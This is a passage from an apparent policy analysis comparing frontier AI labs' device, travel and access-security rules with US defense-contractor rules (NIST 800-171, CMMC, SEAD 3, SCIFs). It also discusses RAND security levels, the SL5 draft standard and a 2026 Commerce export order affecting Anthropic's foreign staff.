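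The measures that labs have adopted contradict the strongest version of his claim, because a company that cared only about speed would have avoided them. Moving a quarter of a group of engineers away from other work slows that work, even if only for a few months. Application allowlisting at Anthropic and restricted projects at OpenAI also make work less convenient, and some OpenAI employees complained about the restrictions.

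Labs appear to have been most willing to hire security staff, manage laptops and close off parts of their offices. These measures take money and some patience but leave most research workflows intact. Labs have been slower to adopt measures that would change researchers' daily work. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic was still only planning to run some of its models in isolated environments.

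Some of the delay may also have technical causes. Building an isolated research network takes time even for a company that has decided to pay for it, and a rushed system could create new weaknesses. Public evidence is not enough to distinguish this explanation from DePue's. A clearer test would be whether a lab postponed a model or slowed a major research project because its security was not ready, while a competitor kept going.

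## What US defense contractors must do

Defense contractors also compete with one another, but the US government writes minimum security rules into their contracts. Spending money on security should put a contractor at less of a disadvantage, because its rivals must follow the same rules.

The rules for contractors depend on the information involved. A company that holds controlled unclassified information (CUI) must control the computers and phones that handle it, but does not have to ask about its employees' personal travel. An employee with a security clearance must report private trips abroad. People who enter a room for classified work usually have to leave their phones and smartwatches outside. The same employee can be subject to all of these rules.

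| Who or what the rules cover | Main rules | Devices | Private trips abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that handle CUI | NIST SP 800-171, Revision 2 | Controls on mobile devices, outside systems, removable media and software | No reporting rule |
| Employees with a clearance | 32 CFR Part 117 and Directive 3 | Classified work only on computers the government has authorized | Report in advance; the government can refuse some trips |
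| Rooms for classified work | Intelligence community and Pentagon rules | Personal phones, smartwatches and laptops generally stay outside | Not covered |
| Universities with large federal research budgets | A 2021 presidential memorandum | At Emory University, loaner devices for official trips to listed countries | Not covered by the loaner rule |

### Companies that handle CUI

CUI includes material such as unclassified technical drawings of military equipment. Defense contracts that involve it normally contain a clause requiring the company to follow Special Publication 800-171, a security standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

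The Pentagon relies on about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Companies that hold only basic contract information must meet 15 security requirements, and those that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI) must meet 110. The Pentagon planned to add 24 more for the most critical CUI.

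The standard exists in two versions that matter here. The Pentagon enforces Revision 2, while NIST published the newer Revision 3 in May 2024.

| Subject | Revision 2, now enforced | Revision 3, not yet enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile devices | Control their connection and encrypt CUI on them | Set rules for their use, authorize each connection and encrypt CUI |
| Outside systems, including personal devices | Verify and limit their use | Ban them unless the company has specifically authorized them and checked their security |
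| Removable media | Control their use, and ban portable storage that has no identifiable owner | Similar |
| Software | Block unauthorized programs or allow only approved ones | Allow only approved programs |
| High-risk travel | No requirement | Issue specially configured devices and take security measures on return |

Revision 2's rule on mobile devices reads, in full, "Control connection of mobile devices." NIST's accompanying discussion, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*, gives smartphones, tablets and e-readers as examples. Revision 3 merged a separate requirement to encrypt CUI on these devices into the mobile device rule, as CSF Tools' *03.01.18* shows. Mergers like this one help explain why Revision 3 has only 97 requirements (Holland & Knight, 2025), and the lower number doesn't mean that it is more lenient.

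Neither revision bans personal devices. Revision 3 of NIST's *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2024) treats an employee's own phone as an external system. A contractor may forbid such phones. If it allows them, it must first set security requirements and verify that the phone meets them. Encrypting a separate work container on the phone is enough. A contractor could therefore let staff read CUI on their own phones and still comply.

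Companies can also choose how to restrict removable media, such as flash drives and external hard disks. They can ban it, allow only certain types, or physically block the ports. STIG Viewer reproduces NIST's example of a cage around a workstation that keeps people from plugging anything in.

The two revisions differ most on software. Revision 2 allows contractors to use a blocklist, which stops only the programs on it and so is unlikely to stop new malware. Revision 3 requires application allowlisting, but contractors can meet the current standard, Revision 2, without it.

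### The rule for high-risk travel

Revision 3 is also the first version to require travel devices. A company must issue specially configured equipment to people traveling to high-risk locations and apply security measures to it when they come back. NIST left blanks for the exact configurations and measures.

To follow the rule, a company decides which locations are a concern and how to configure devices safely for travel there. NIST suggests a clean hard drive, only a few applications and stricter settings. Someone checks the configuration before the traveler leaves. After the trip, staff examine the device for physical tampering, then erase its storage and reinstall the software. The device is in effect a loaner, although the company could also reconfigure a laptop the traveler already uses.

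In 2025 the Pentagon chose its own values for the blanks in Revision 3, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *DoD Specifies Implementation Requirements for NIST 800-171 Cyber Standard* (2025). In broad terms, under these values, devices taken on travel must hold no CUI and be unable to process it, unless the government's contracting officer makes a written exception. On return, the company must inspect and wipe the device.

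As written, the rule does not list countries or require employees to get permission to travel. It covers only company-issued equipment, so it would not stop an employee from taking a personal phone.

For now, the rule does not bind contractors. The standard contract clause normally requires the version of the NIST standard in force when the government invites bids, so Revision 3 would have applied automatically. The Pentagon prevented this on May 2, 2024, shortly before NIST published Revision 3, by issuing an exception to its own rules called a "class deviation". The July 2026 *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* from the Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called, confirm that it still enforces Revision 2.

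Some contractors may still bar staff from taking ordinary work laptops to high-risk destinations. An appendix to Revision 2 lists special configurations for high-risk areas among the practices NIST expected companies to have without being told. That expectation has little effect on an assessment, which covers only the 110 requirements. But the 2026 procedures let officials who manage individual programs require additional protections, so a particular contract could already include a travel rule.

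### Who checks the companies

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program in 2020 to check whether contractors were following rules they had already accepted in their contracts. Level 1 covers the 15 basic requirements, and level 2 covers the 110 requirements for controlled unclassified information (CUI). Level 3 is for the most critical CUI.

The program was to start in four phases. GovDataHosting's *The Self-Assessment Grace Period Is Ending*, a vendor's guide written before the plans changed, gives the original dates.

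| Phase | Planned start | Main change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 10, 2025 | Companies assess themselves at levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| 2 | November 10, 2026 | Independent assessors check most companies at level 2 | Suspended on July 13, 2026 |
| 3 | November 2027 | Government assessors check companies at level 3 | On hold |
| 4 | November 2028 | The full program applies | On hold |

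The Pentagon expected most companies with CUI to need an outside assessment. It projected that 35% of defense companies would need one at level 2 and that only 2% would be able to assess themselves, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). With GAO's figure of 200,000 companies, that would mean about 70,000 outside assessments every three years.

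While the suspension lasts, officials may require only self-assessments. They must also remove outside assessments from current calls for bids, and from existing contracts at the next suitable opportunity. A company with CUI assesses itself every three years and affirms each year that it still complies, according to the Department of War's CMMC page. The government will still assess some companies itself, but the page doesn't give a number.

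The Pentagon's reason for the suspension was cost. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the program was creating "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (Stone, Reuters, 2026) reported that industry executives had warned the program was driving small suppliers out of military work. Separately, GAO found in March 2026 that the Pentagon had not documented what it would do if there were too few private assessors.

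The assessments may not have been the main expense. The Pentagon asked for comments, and *CMMC Pause*, a summary of press reporting by the security company Hive Systems, describes internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses, 509 from the defense industry. Respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information needed protection, and some also mentioned assessors' fees. If most of the money goes to security measures that the contracts required anyway, pausing the assessments saves little, except for companies that use the pause to cut back on those measures.

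The suspension may not last in its present form. A Pentagon task force has outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems says the options include moving to Revision 3 and restarting outside assessments for fewer companies. The Pentagon had adopted neither by the end of October 2026. If it moves to Revision 3, allowlisting and the travel rule would become requirements at the same time.

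### Cleared contractors and private travel

Classified information falls under a different system, the National Industrial Security Program. Its rules for companies are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, often called the NISPOM rule after the manual it replaced. A cleared contractor must appoint a security officer, train its employees, run an insider-threat program and report certain events to the government. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees compliance for most defense companies.

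Part 117 also applies Security Executive Agent Directive 3 to contractors. The Director of National Intelligence signed the directive in December 2016, according to *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing by the director's office (ODNI). It took effect in June 2017 and covers government employees as well as contractors with access to any classified information. Jones (2017) told Defense Logistics Agency staff in *Employees, contractors must now report all foreign travel, other activities* that agencies may add stricter requirements.

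Under the directive, someone planning a holiday abroad has to submit an itinerary beforehand, with details such as dates, transport, passport information, foreign traveling companions and any planned contact with foreign governments, companies or citizens. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Attention Security Managers and FSOs* (2017), describes this travel report as a step toward advance approval and a security briefing.

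Travelers can report an unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico after they return, but they must do so within five days. In an emergency, such as a relative's sudden illness, they should at least tell a supervisor before leaving and file the full report afterward. US territories such as Puerto Rico do not count as foreign.

The head of a federal agency, or someone the head appoints, can also refuse a private trip, according to ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances. The directive allows this only for trips that pose an unacceptable risk, when the agency cannot reasonably ensure the safety of the traveler or of classified information.

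It is less clear how often a contractor's employee needs approval to travel. The directive requires it, but much of the practical guidance for industry is about reporting. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Job Aid* (2022) is a checklist for company security officers to record trips. One contractor's version, CyberMyte's *Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting Form*, has instructions for employees to read some travel advice, fill in their details and return the form to the security office, but none to wait for permission. Contractors' employees must therefore report trips in advance, but whether they need approval for each trip probably depends on the agency and the contract.

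Employees with access to particularly sensitive programs may face additional requirements. DCSA's *SEAD3 Reporting Desktop Aid for Cleared Industry* tells contractors to consult their government customers about travel by anyone with access to a special access program or to sensitive compartmented information, which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods.

### Business trips and reports on return

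The directive treats official travel differently by letting each agency decide what its people must report, since the government usually knows about those trips already.

Some business travel by contractors is hard to classify as official or unofficial. An engineer who visits a US base in Germany under a defense contract is clearly on official duty. If the same engineer goes to a trade fair in Munich to sell a civilian product, the trip is work for the company but not for the government. Crowell & Moring's summary uses the term "non-work related" travel, which would exclude the trade fair. The directive's own term is "unofficial", which could well include it, so a careful security officer would ask for a report.

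After a private trip, the traveler must report anything important that was not in the itinerary, including suspicious events, trouble with foreign police or customs, and unplanned contact with foreign officials, companies or citizens. For example, the report would include a stranger at a hotel bar who asked detailed questions about the traveler's work. The security officer can pass the information to investigators, who may notice that several employees have met the same stranger.

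Crowell & Moring notes that people with access to classified information must also report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection or personal obligation. A friendship that begins on holiday can therefore require another report months after the trip.

### What a missed report can cost

An employee who fails to report a trip, or who travels after being refused permission, can lose eligibility for access to classified information, the most serious penalty in the directive. The penalty is administrative, not criminal, but it can end a career because a company that hired someone for classified work may have no other work for them.

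An employee would not normally lose a clearance over an honest mistake. The officials who judge clearances consider how serious an omission was, whether it was deliberate and whether the employee corrected it. Hiding a trip is much riskier. The government's clearance questionnaire asks about past foreign travel, so officials can discover an unreported trip years later, and a deliberately false answer can be a crime.

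The government needed several years to extend this system to industry. Part 117 took effect in February 2021, but contractors under the Pentagon's oversight did not have to start reporting private foreign travel until August 24, 2022. The difficulty, according to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, was that more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 facilities would produce thousands of reports, which security staff would have to enter one by one in a government database. Requiring employees to report private travel takes little technology, but it does take staff to read the reports.

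Directive 3 doesn't restrict which laptop or phone an employee may take on holiday. CyberMyte's form points travelers to counterintelligence tips and State Department advisories, neither of which is binding. A cleared engineer could therefore report a trip correctly and still take a private phone containing colleagues' names and numbers to a high-risk destination.

### Rooms for classified work

The strictest device rules apply to places rather than people. For their most closely held material, intelligence agencies require a specially built and accredited room called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Contractors operate many SCIFs on their own premises, under standards based on Intelligence Community Directive 705.

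Visitors usually leave their phones, smartwatches and personal laptops in lockers outside the door. Silencing a phone or switching it to flight mode is not enough. The standards allow agencies to make exceptions within the United States if they take countermeasures, but are generally stricter about personal devices abroad.

Watches cause the most confusion because some do little more than count steps, while others work like small phones. In 2016 the Pentagon allowed some simple fitness trackers in classified spaces if they had no microphone, camera, or cellular or Wi-Fi connection. Whether a particular watch is allowed depends on its features and on the official responsible for the room. People who need wireless hearing aids or other wireless medical devices can apply for approval.

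In May 2018, the Pentagon set a simpler rule for its own headquarters. Staff, contractors and visitors had to leave mobile devices in storage containers outside any area where people handle or discuss classified information. The rule covered both government-issued and private phones.

Part 117 is less specific about contractor rooms that hold classified material but are not SCIFs. It prohibits classified conversations where unauthorized people could intercept them. It also requires companies to have a system for detecting material that people bring in or take out without permission, which includes inspecting people at entrances or exits. A company can ban phones from a particular room to meet these requirements if its government overseers agree.

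Computers inside these rooms need their own authorization before anyone uses them for classified work, which in practice excludes personal laptops. A contractor could allow CUI work on a personal laptop by enrolling the laptop in the company's device management, but that isn't enough for classified work.

A sign and a row of lockers won't stop someone who forgets to take off a watch or hides a second phone, unless a guard or a detector notices. In 2023, after Air National Guard member Jack Teixeira posted classified documents online, the Pentagon told its components to plan for electronic detection of devices in their most secure rooms. Better detectors would help against hidden phones, but Teixeira had carried paper documents home and photographed them there, so exit inspections matter even where nobody brings in a phone.

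### Loaner devices at universities

Universities offer a civilian comparison because their researchers travel often and are used to sharing their work. Universities that handle CUI for the Pentagon are subject to the same NIST standard and the same suspension of outside assessments as companies. Their technology association, EDUCAUSE, has asked for more flexible requirements (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

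Some universities have device rules for travel that apply even when no CUI is involved. Emory University's *Changes to Laptop Loaner Tracking for Travel to High-Risk Locations* (2026), a March presentation to staff, describes loaner devices as mandatory since late 2025 for official travel to China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Russian-controlled parts of Ukraine. The rule also covers every country under one of the State Department's two highest warning levels. Those levels mostly reflect dangers to travelers, such as crime, war and wrongful detention, rather than to their devices.

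Emory traces the rule to National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which President Trump issued in January 2021. The memorandum required federal agencies to have research institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding certify that they have a research security program. The program must cover foreign travel security, cybersecurity, insider-threat awareness and, where appropriate, export control training.

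The memorandum does not require loaner laptops. White House guidance from January 2022 called for travel policies that included help with securing electronic devices. Further guidelines in July 2024 called for regular training on travel security and, for research awards that agencies consider risky, a record of foreign trips. Agencies then had to write their own policies and give universities time to comply, which may explain Emory's date of late 2025. But the presentation does not name the federal document that made the recommendation an obligation.

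Most likely, the government requires a travel security program and Emory chose to make loaner devices mandatory as part of its own. Other universities could meet the same federal requirement with different measures. Emory's rule is therefore good evidence that a large research employer can require loaners for business trips, but weak evidence that employers nationwide must do so.

Staff request a laptop through the university's online form, which now includes a question about whether it is for the loaner program. If they answer yes, the form shows more fields and sends a ticket to the local IT department, which provides a laptop from its own stock or passes the request to the central office. The rule does not cover private trips.

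Emory started the program in 2024, and by March 2026 the central office had handled fewer than 10 requests. The university thinks local departments lent most of the laptops from their own stock, but it had not been counting those loans. It did not begin recording all requests until March 2, 2026, several months after the rule became mandatory, so before then it could not have shown how many travelers to China had taken a loaner.

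### How well contractors comply

Contractors, too, do not always follow the written rules. In 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general audited how companies protected CUI on their own networks and found that they did not consistently implement the requirements. The failings included weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication and poor protection of removable media. The companies were not a statistical sample, so the audit does not provide a compliance rate for the industry. According to GAO, the Pentagon created CMMC in response to the findings.

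More recent numbers come from the scores that companies give themselves. A company that meets all 110 requirements scores 110. It loses one, three or five points for each one it doesn't meet, depending on the requirement's importance, so the lowest possible score is −203.

*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports an average score of +51 in a May 2026 survey of 302 contractors, up from +33 a year earlier. A company with that score has lost 59 points, so it does not meet at least 12 requirements, and possibly several dozen. It would fail under the CMMC rules, which require at least 88 points for even a conditional pass. A conditional pass gives a company 180 days to fix what is missing.

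Companies cannot defer most of the device requirements, either. Controlling mobile devices, controlling removable media and preventing unauthorized software are each worth five points, and the rules for conditional passes don't let companies defer nearly any requirement worth more than one. Controlling outside systems is worth only one point, but the rules name it as a requirement that companies cannot defer.

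Even the scores may be too high. Only 65% of the contractors were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate, compared with 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024. The survey took place two months before outside assessments were suspended, so the suspension cannot explain the drop. Companies may have looked at their systems more critically as the assessments approached. Only 1% considered themselves completely prepared for certification.

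CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells compliance services to defense contractors and benefits if they feel unprepared. The 1% figure therefore warrants caution, especially since "completely" is a high standard and the survey includes no test for it. The self-reported scores are more persuasive because companies have little reason to understate them.

A contractor's self-assessment can be far from accurate. MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in 2021. The following year, an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations of fraud. Contractors that misstate their security to the government thus risk having to pay a large sum, even without routine outside assessments.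 But the government has to discover the misstatement first, and MORSECORP's wrong score stood for more than two years.

These findings concern CUI. Nobody appears to publish how many cleared employees fail to report a private trip, or how often guards find phones in classified rooms. Compliance with the rules for classified work is probably better, because the penalties are harsher and the government oversees it more closely, but the public evidence does not show by how much.

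## Lab rules and contractor rules compared

The rules for contractors are public, though contractors often fall short of them. The labs' rules have to be pieced together from uneven evidence, so each lab entry in the table has an evidence grade: (a) stated practice, (b) promise, (c) job posting or (e) nothing public. The contractor entries describe the rules in force in late 2026. Both contractor columns can apply to the same company.

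| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | CUI contractor | Cleared contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed device required | Yes for systems with model weights, mostly yes elsewhere (a) | Has managed devices, but may not require them everywhere (a) | Probably, judging by Google's older papers (a) | No, but it must control which devices connect | For classified work, only computers the government has authorized |
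| Approved software only | Yes, with an unknown number of exceptions (a) | Unknown (e) | Unknown (e) | Optional, since it may block listed programs instead | Depends on each computer's authorization |
| Personal-device access | Only if Anthropic manages the device, with some gaps (a) | Unknown, but documents must stay in company systems (a) | Probably not from unmanaged devices (a) | Allowed within limits that the company sets and verifies | Not for classified work |
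| Phones in sensitive rooms | Unknown (e) | Unknown (e) | Unknown (e) | No general ban | Generally banned from SCIFs; varies in other classified rooms |
| Notice of business travel | Unknown, but it planned a mandatory pre-trip orientation (c) | Probably for some trips (c) | Unknown (e) | No rule | Varies by agency and type of trip |
| Notice of private travel | Unknown (e) | Unknown (e) | Unknown (e) | No rule | Yes, in advance |
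| Power to refuse a trip | Unknown (e) | Unknown, but security staff advise leaders on trips (c) | Unknown (e) | No rule | The government can refuse risky private trips |
| Loaner devices | Unknown, but it prefers engineers who have protected devices abroad (c) | Unknown (e) | Unknown (e) | Not yet; only in Revision 3 | No rule for private trips |
| Inspection on return | Unknown (e) | Unknown (e) | Unknown (e) | Not yet; only in Revision 3 | No device check, but travelers must report incidents |
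| Outside assessment | Yearly review of whether it follows its procedures (b) | Unknown, but outside researchers will join a security sprint (b) | Unknown (e) | Mostly suspended since July 2026 | Government oversight |
| Penalty | Unknown (e) | Mishandling restricted data counts as misconduct (a) | Unknown (e) | The company can pay heavily for misstating its security | The employee can lose access to classified information |

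The unknowns for Google DeepMind are less significant than those for the other two labs, because Google's company-wide documents may contain some of the missing information without naming DeepMind.

Anthropic's stated rules on software and personal devices go further than the CUI standard the Pentagon enforces, so contractors are not stricter on every row. The evidence about labs' travel rules is much thinner. Of the 15 lab entries on travel, 11 have no public evidence and the other four rest on job postings. Employees of cleared contractors must report private trips, and an outside authority can refuse some of them. No lab is known to have either rule.

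### A conference in Shanghai

Suppose a researcher who works with unreleased models attends a five-day conference in Shanghai, then spends a week with family in another Chinese city. Two engineers, one at a CUI contractor and one with a security clearance, attend the same conference and also have relatives to visit. The cleared engineer is a US citizen, as nearly all clearance holders are.

The cleared engineer has the most to do before leaving. The family week is a private trip, so the engineer must submit an itinerary in advance, including any contact planned with relatives who are Chinese citizens. The government can refuse permission. The conference is harder to classify, but a careful security officer would want that reported too. The CUI contractor does not have to ask its engineer about either week.

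OpenAI's security team would probably learn about the conference in China from the travel booking. The duties OpenAI lists for its travel security manager for Asia-Pacific include high-risk reviews and traveler briefings, which a trip to China would probably involve. Anthropic planned similar programs in 2024, so a briefing is likely at both companies, though neither has said publicly that it treats China as high-risk. It is unknown whether either company could forbid the trip, and nothing is public about Google DeepMind's procedure.

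A lab could notice the family week more easily than an ordinary holiday. If the company books the return flight, its records will show a stay of about 12 days for a five-day event, and the researcher will probably have requested leave for the rest. Security staff could ask about the extra week, but outsiders cannot know whether they would, or whether the researcher would have to answer.

US export law applies to all three travelers, whatever their employers' policies. It restricts taking controlled technology to China without a license, whether on a laptop or on paper. Khawam and Schnabel argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, July 2026) that a frontier model's outputs can sometimes count as controlled technology. A researcher might therefore break the law by taking a laptop to China if it holds results from a test of a model's knowledge of chemical weapons. Most work files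 would not raise this problem, but someone has to check what is on the laptop.

The CUI engineer must encrypt any CUI on a laptop or phone but may travel with their usual equipment, unless the employer or a contract is stricter. The cleared engineer has to leave classified files behind but can take a private phone. An Emory University professor traveling on university business would have to use a loaner device, a stricter rule than the standard the Pentagon enforces. The Anthropic researcher's work laptop would almost certainly be a managed device that runs only approved software. It is unknown whether Anthropic or OpenAI would replace a researcher's work laptop with a loaner for travel.

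The Anthropic researcher probably couldn't carry out sensitive operations from the hotel in Shanghai, but might still be able to open email and shared documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a stricter rule at level 4 of their scale, under which staff can access sensitive research only from a few approved, fixed locations, and so not while traveling, even over an encrypted connection.

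If a stranger at the conference dinner asks detailed questions about the travelers' work, the cleared engineer must report the approach. A lab might ask its employees to do the same in its briefing, but no lab has published such a requirement.

None of the contractor rules in the table stops the engineers from using their own phones at a relative's home during the second week. The lab researcher might have no duties that week beyond confidentiality, or might have had to send the work laptop home with a colleague. If the researcher is a Chinese citizen, the exit rules of September 2026 add a small risk that they won't be able to leave the country.

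After the trip, the cleared engineer must report unplanned contacts and anything suspicious. No general rule currently requires anyone to examine the three travelers' equipment. A lab's health monitoring would probably check the researcher's laptop at the next login, but it could miss hardware that someone added in a hotel room. A lab could dismiss a researcher who broke a travel rule. The cleared engineer could also lose the clearance, and with it access to similar jobs elsewhere.

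### Why the rules differ

Contractors protect information that the government owns or controls, and they accept the government's conditions in return for the work. A lab mostly protects its own inventions, so it may decide that a training method is not worth the inconvenience of guarding, or even publish it. Outsiders can rarely overrule that decision, since California's law lets developers choose their own device rules.

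A lab that takes a defense contract involving CUI must follow the contractor rules on the systems that hold the CUI. If it trains its models on separate systems, the rules do not automatically apply to those. A lab's status as a defense contractor is therefore weak evidence about how its researchers travel.

Clearances are another reason for the difference. The government investigates clearance holders using records that private employers cannot see, and it normally clears only US citizens. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That figure overstates the share who could not get a clearance, because it includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad. But a lab that required clearances for all its research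 would still lose many of its researchers.

Contractors also follow fixed standards, while labs rely on their own judgment. With a fixed standard, an assessor can check whether a company meets each requirement, and the results are roughly comparable across companies. But the government revises standards much more slowly than a company can strengthen or weaken its own rules. For example, the standard the Pentagon enforces still does not require application allowlisting. Anthropic adopted allowlisting without waiting for a law and could also drop it, provided it disclosed the change.

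### What the June 2026 order did to Anthropic's staff

In June 2026 the US government briefly imposed a nationality-based rule on Anthropic that was stricter than anything in the CUI standard. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered foreign nationals whom Anthropic employed in the United States. The letter reportedly followed a warning from another US company that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to powerful hacking abilities.

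Anthropic could not separate its customers by nationality at short notice. In a statement quoted by LBC, it said it had to "abruptly disable" both models for all of them. The company also cut off its own foreign-national employees, which was presumably easier because US employers check each new hire's right to work and so have some record of citizenship.

On June 26 a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign-national employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but it did not mention Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30. These employees therefore lost access to Mythos 5 for about 14 days and to Fable 5 for about 18.

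Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the first letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time that the government had not made the letter public. US export rules normally do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, but Anthropic's statement used the broader term "foreign national", so it is unclear whether employees with green cards lost access too. The number of employees affected and the amount of work they lost are also unknown.

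An order like this ignores most of the factors device and travel rules cover. It would have cut off a Canadian engineer who had never taken a work laptop abroad, but could have let an American with large debts and secret foreign business partners keep access. The order may also have made the original problem harder to fix. If some of the people who best understood the models' safeguards were foreign nationals, Anthropic had to repair the safeguards without their full help.

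The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and had previously advised that remote access to software was not an export. Chipmakers, defense contractors and similar companies have for decades managed their foreign staff under the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the US as an export to that person's home country. One of the two legal grounds in the letter concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the license requirement covered people of every foreign nationality. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its authority.

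The settlement covered only those two models, so the government could do the same to another lab. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models altogether, before the industry objected. A lab that already records who can access which model, and why, would be in a better position to propose a narrower restriction, though the government might not accept it.

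### The case for contractor rules

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) links its security levels for model weights to the rules for contractors. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. Level 3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171 (the CUI standard) or an equivalent, with those in CMMC level 3 to be adopted later. Level 4 adds strict application allowlisting, a ban on unauthorized devices and occasional tests of employees' integrity. Level 5 calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret and sensitive compartmented information.

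On this scale, the CUI rules provide only part of the protection a lab needs against criminals and insiders, and they are too weak against the intelligence services now reported to be targeting AI companies. Anyone arguing for contractor rules therefore needs to specify which ones. Even a promise to follow NIST SP 800-171 would not settle whether a travel rule applies, because only Revision 3 has one and RAND's summary of level 3 does not specify a revision.

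At RAND's level 3, a lab has to assume that some attackers already have unexpected access. This reasoning about insiders applies to device rules because an outsider who controls an employee's laptop can do much of what the employee could. The same controls limit both insiders and outsiders, so a lab has good reason to restrict devices even if it trusts all its staff.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which is based on RAND's security levels, also covers travel and personal relationships. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published this first draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants labs to be able to reach security level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft sorts all positions into five sensitivity levels according to their access to the most capable models and critical systems. Employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs from sensitivity level 3, and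 must also give notice of travel from level 4. Level 5 adds restrictions that continue after employees leave the company. Staff at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire.

The draft mentions notice of travel but not permission, which makes it milder than the contractor rules on that point. It is stricter about repeat checks, which would take place every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The most protected rooms would also exclude wireless devices, as SCIFs generally do. The acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief, so senior security staff at both companies contributed. That does not mean they endorse the draft or that either lab plans to adopt it.

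Another argument for common rules is economic. Much of the damage from stolen weights may fall on people outside the company, so a lab that considers only its own losses will spend too little on protection. Rules for all labs would also address DePue's complaint that competition puts cautious labs at a disadvantage.

One account of past practice supports the case for a binding minimum. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held model weights, which RAND's scale prohibits at level 2 and above. The speaker named no lab and expected the practice to decline, so the remark is weak evidence about any company today. But it suggests that not every lab had voluntarily adopted even the easier measures.

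Outsiders cannot check the entries on the lab side of the table, and an outside assessment would help with that. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts which security work mattered most. Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies ranked seventh in importance. Irregular, which sells such assessments and employs several of the authors, helped design the study, a conflict the paper discloses. The Pentagon suspended its own outside assessments because of worries about cost, but those worries have little force for companies that spend billions of dollars on training models.

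This evidence supports stronger and better-checked rules more than it supports copying the contractor system. RAND's benchmarks are expert estimates, and the experts agreed much less about levels 4 and 5 than about the lower ones. Some thought level 3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The contractors' record is another reason for caution, because the average company in the 2026 survey scored far below the passing mark after years under fixed rules.

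### The case against

The most obvious drawback of stricter security is that it slows work. RAND expects level 4 to require "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below it. Some of its experts wanted to reduce the number of people authorized to access the weights to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. The problem is worse for research secrets, because AI researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas, which strict separation can prevent.

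Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts who wanted strong security generally accepted that it would be expensive, and those who stressed the expense generally accepted that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. Nobody has published a measurement of how much a travel rule or a phone ban slows a lab down, so confident claims on either side go beyond the evidence. The burden also varies greatly by rule. Lending a researcher a laptop for 12 days takes a few hours of an IT worker's time, while moving all sensitive work into sealed rooms would change almost everyone's workday.

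A second objection is that labs could lose researchers to foreign competitors, which Khawam and Schnabel warn may happen if foreign nationals expect employers to treat them as suspects. China has programs to recruit top scientists, including some with no previous ties to the country. The concern is plausible but applies much more to a citizenship requirement than to a travel form. Many researchers already work under travel rules at universities, and there is no public count of how many refused a job because of them.

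Contractor rules can also lead to discrimination by origin, even when they don't mention origin. A duty to report private trips to China applies to everyone, but an employee with parents in Shanghai will report far more often than a colleague whose parents live in Ohio. If managers then give sensitive projects to people with fewer reports, the rule limits the first employee's career even though no one has found a security problem. A lab could reduce this risk by keeping travel reports from the managers who decide on promotions.

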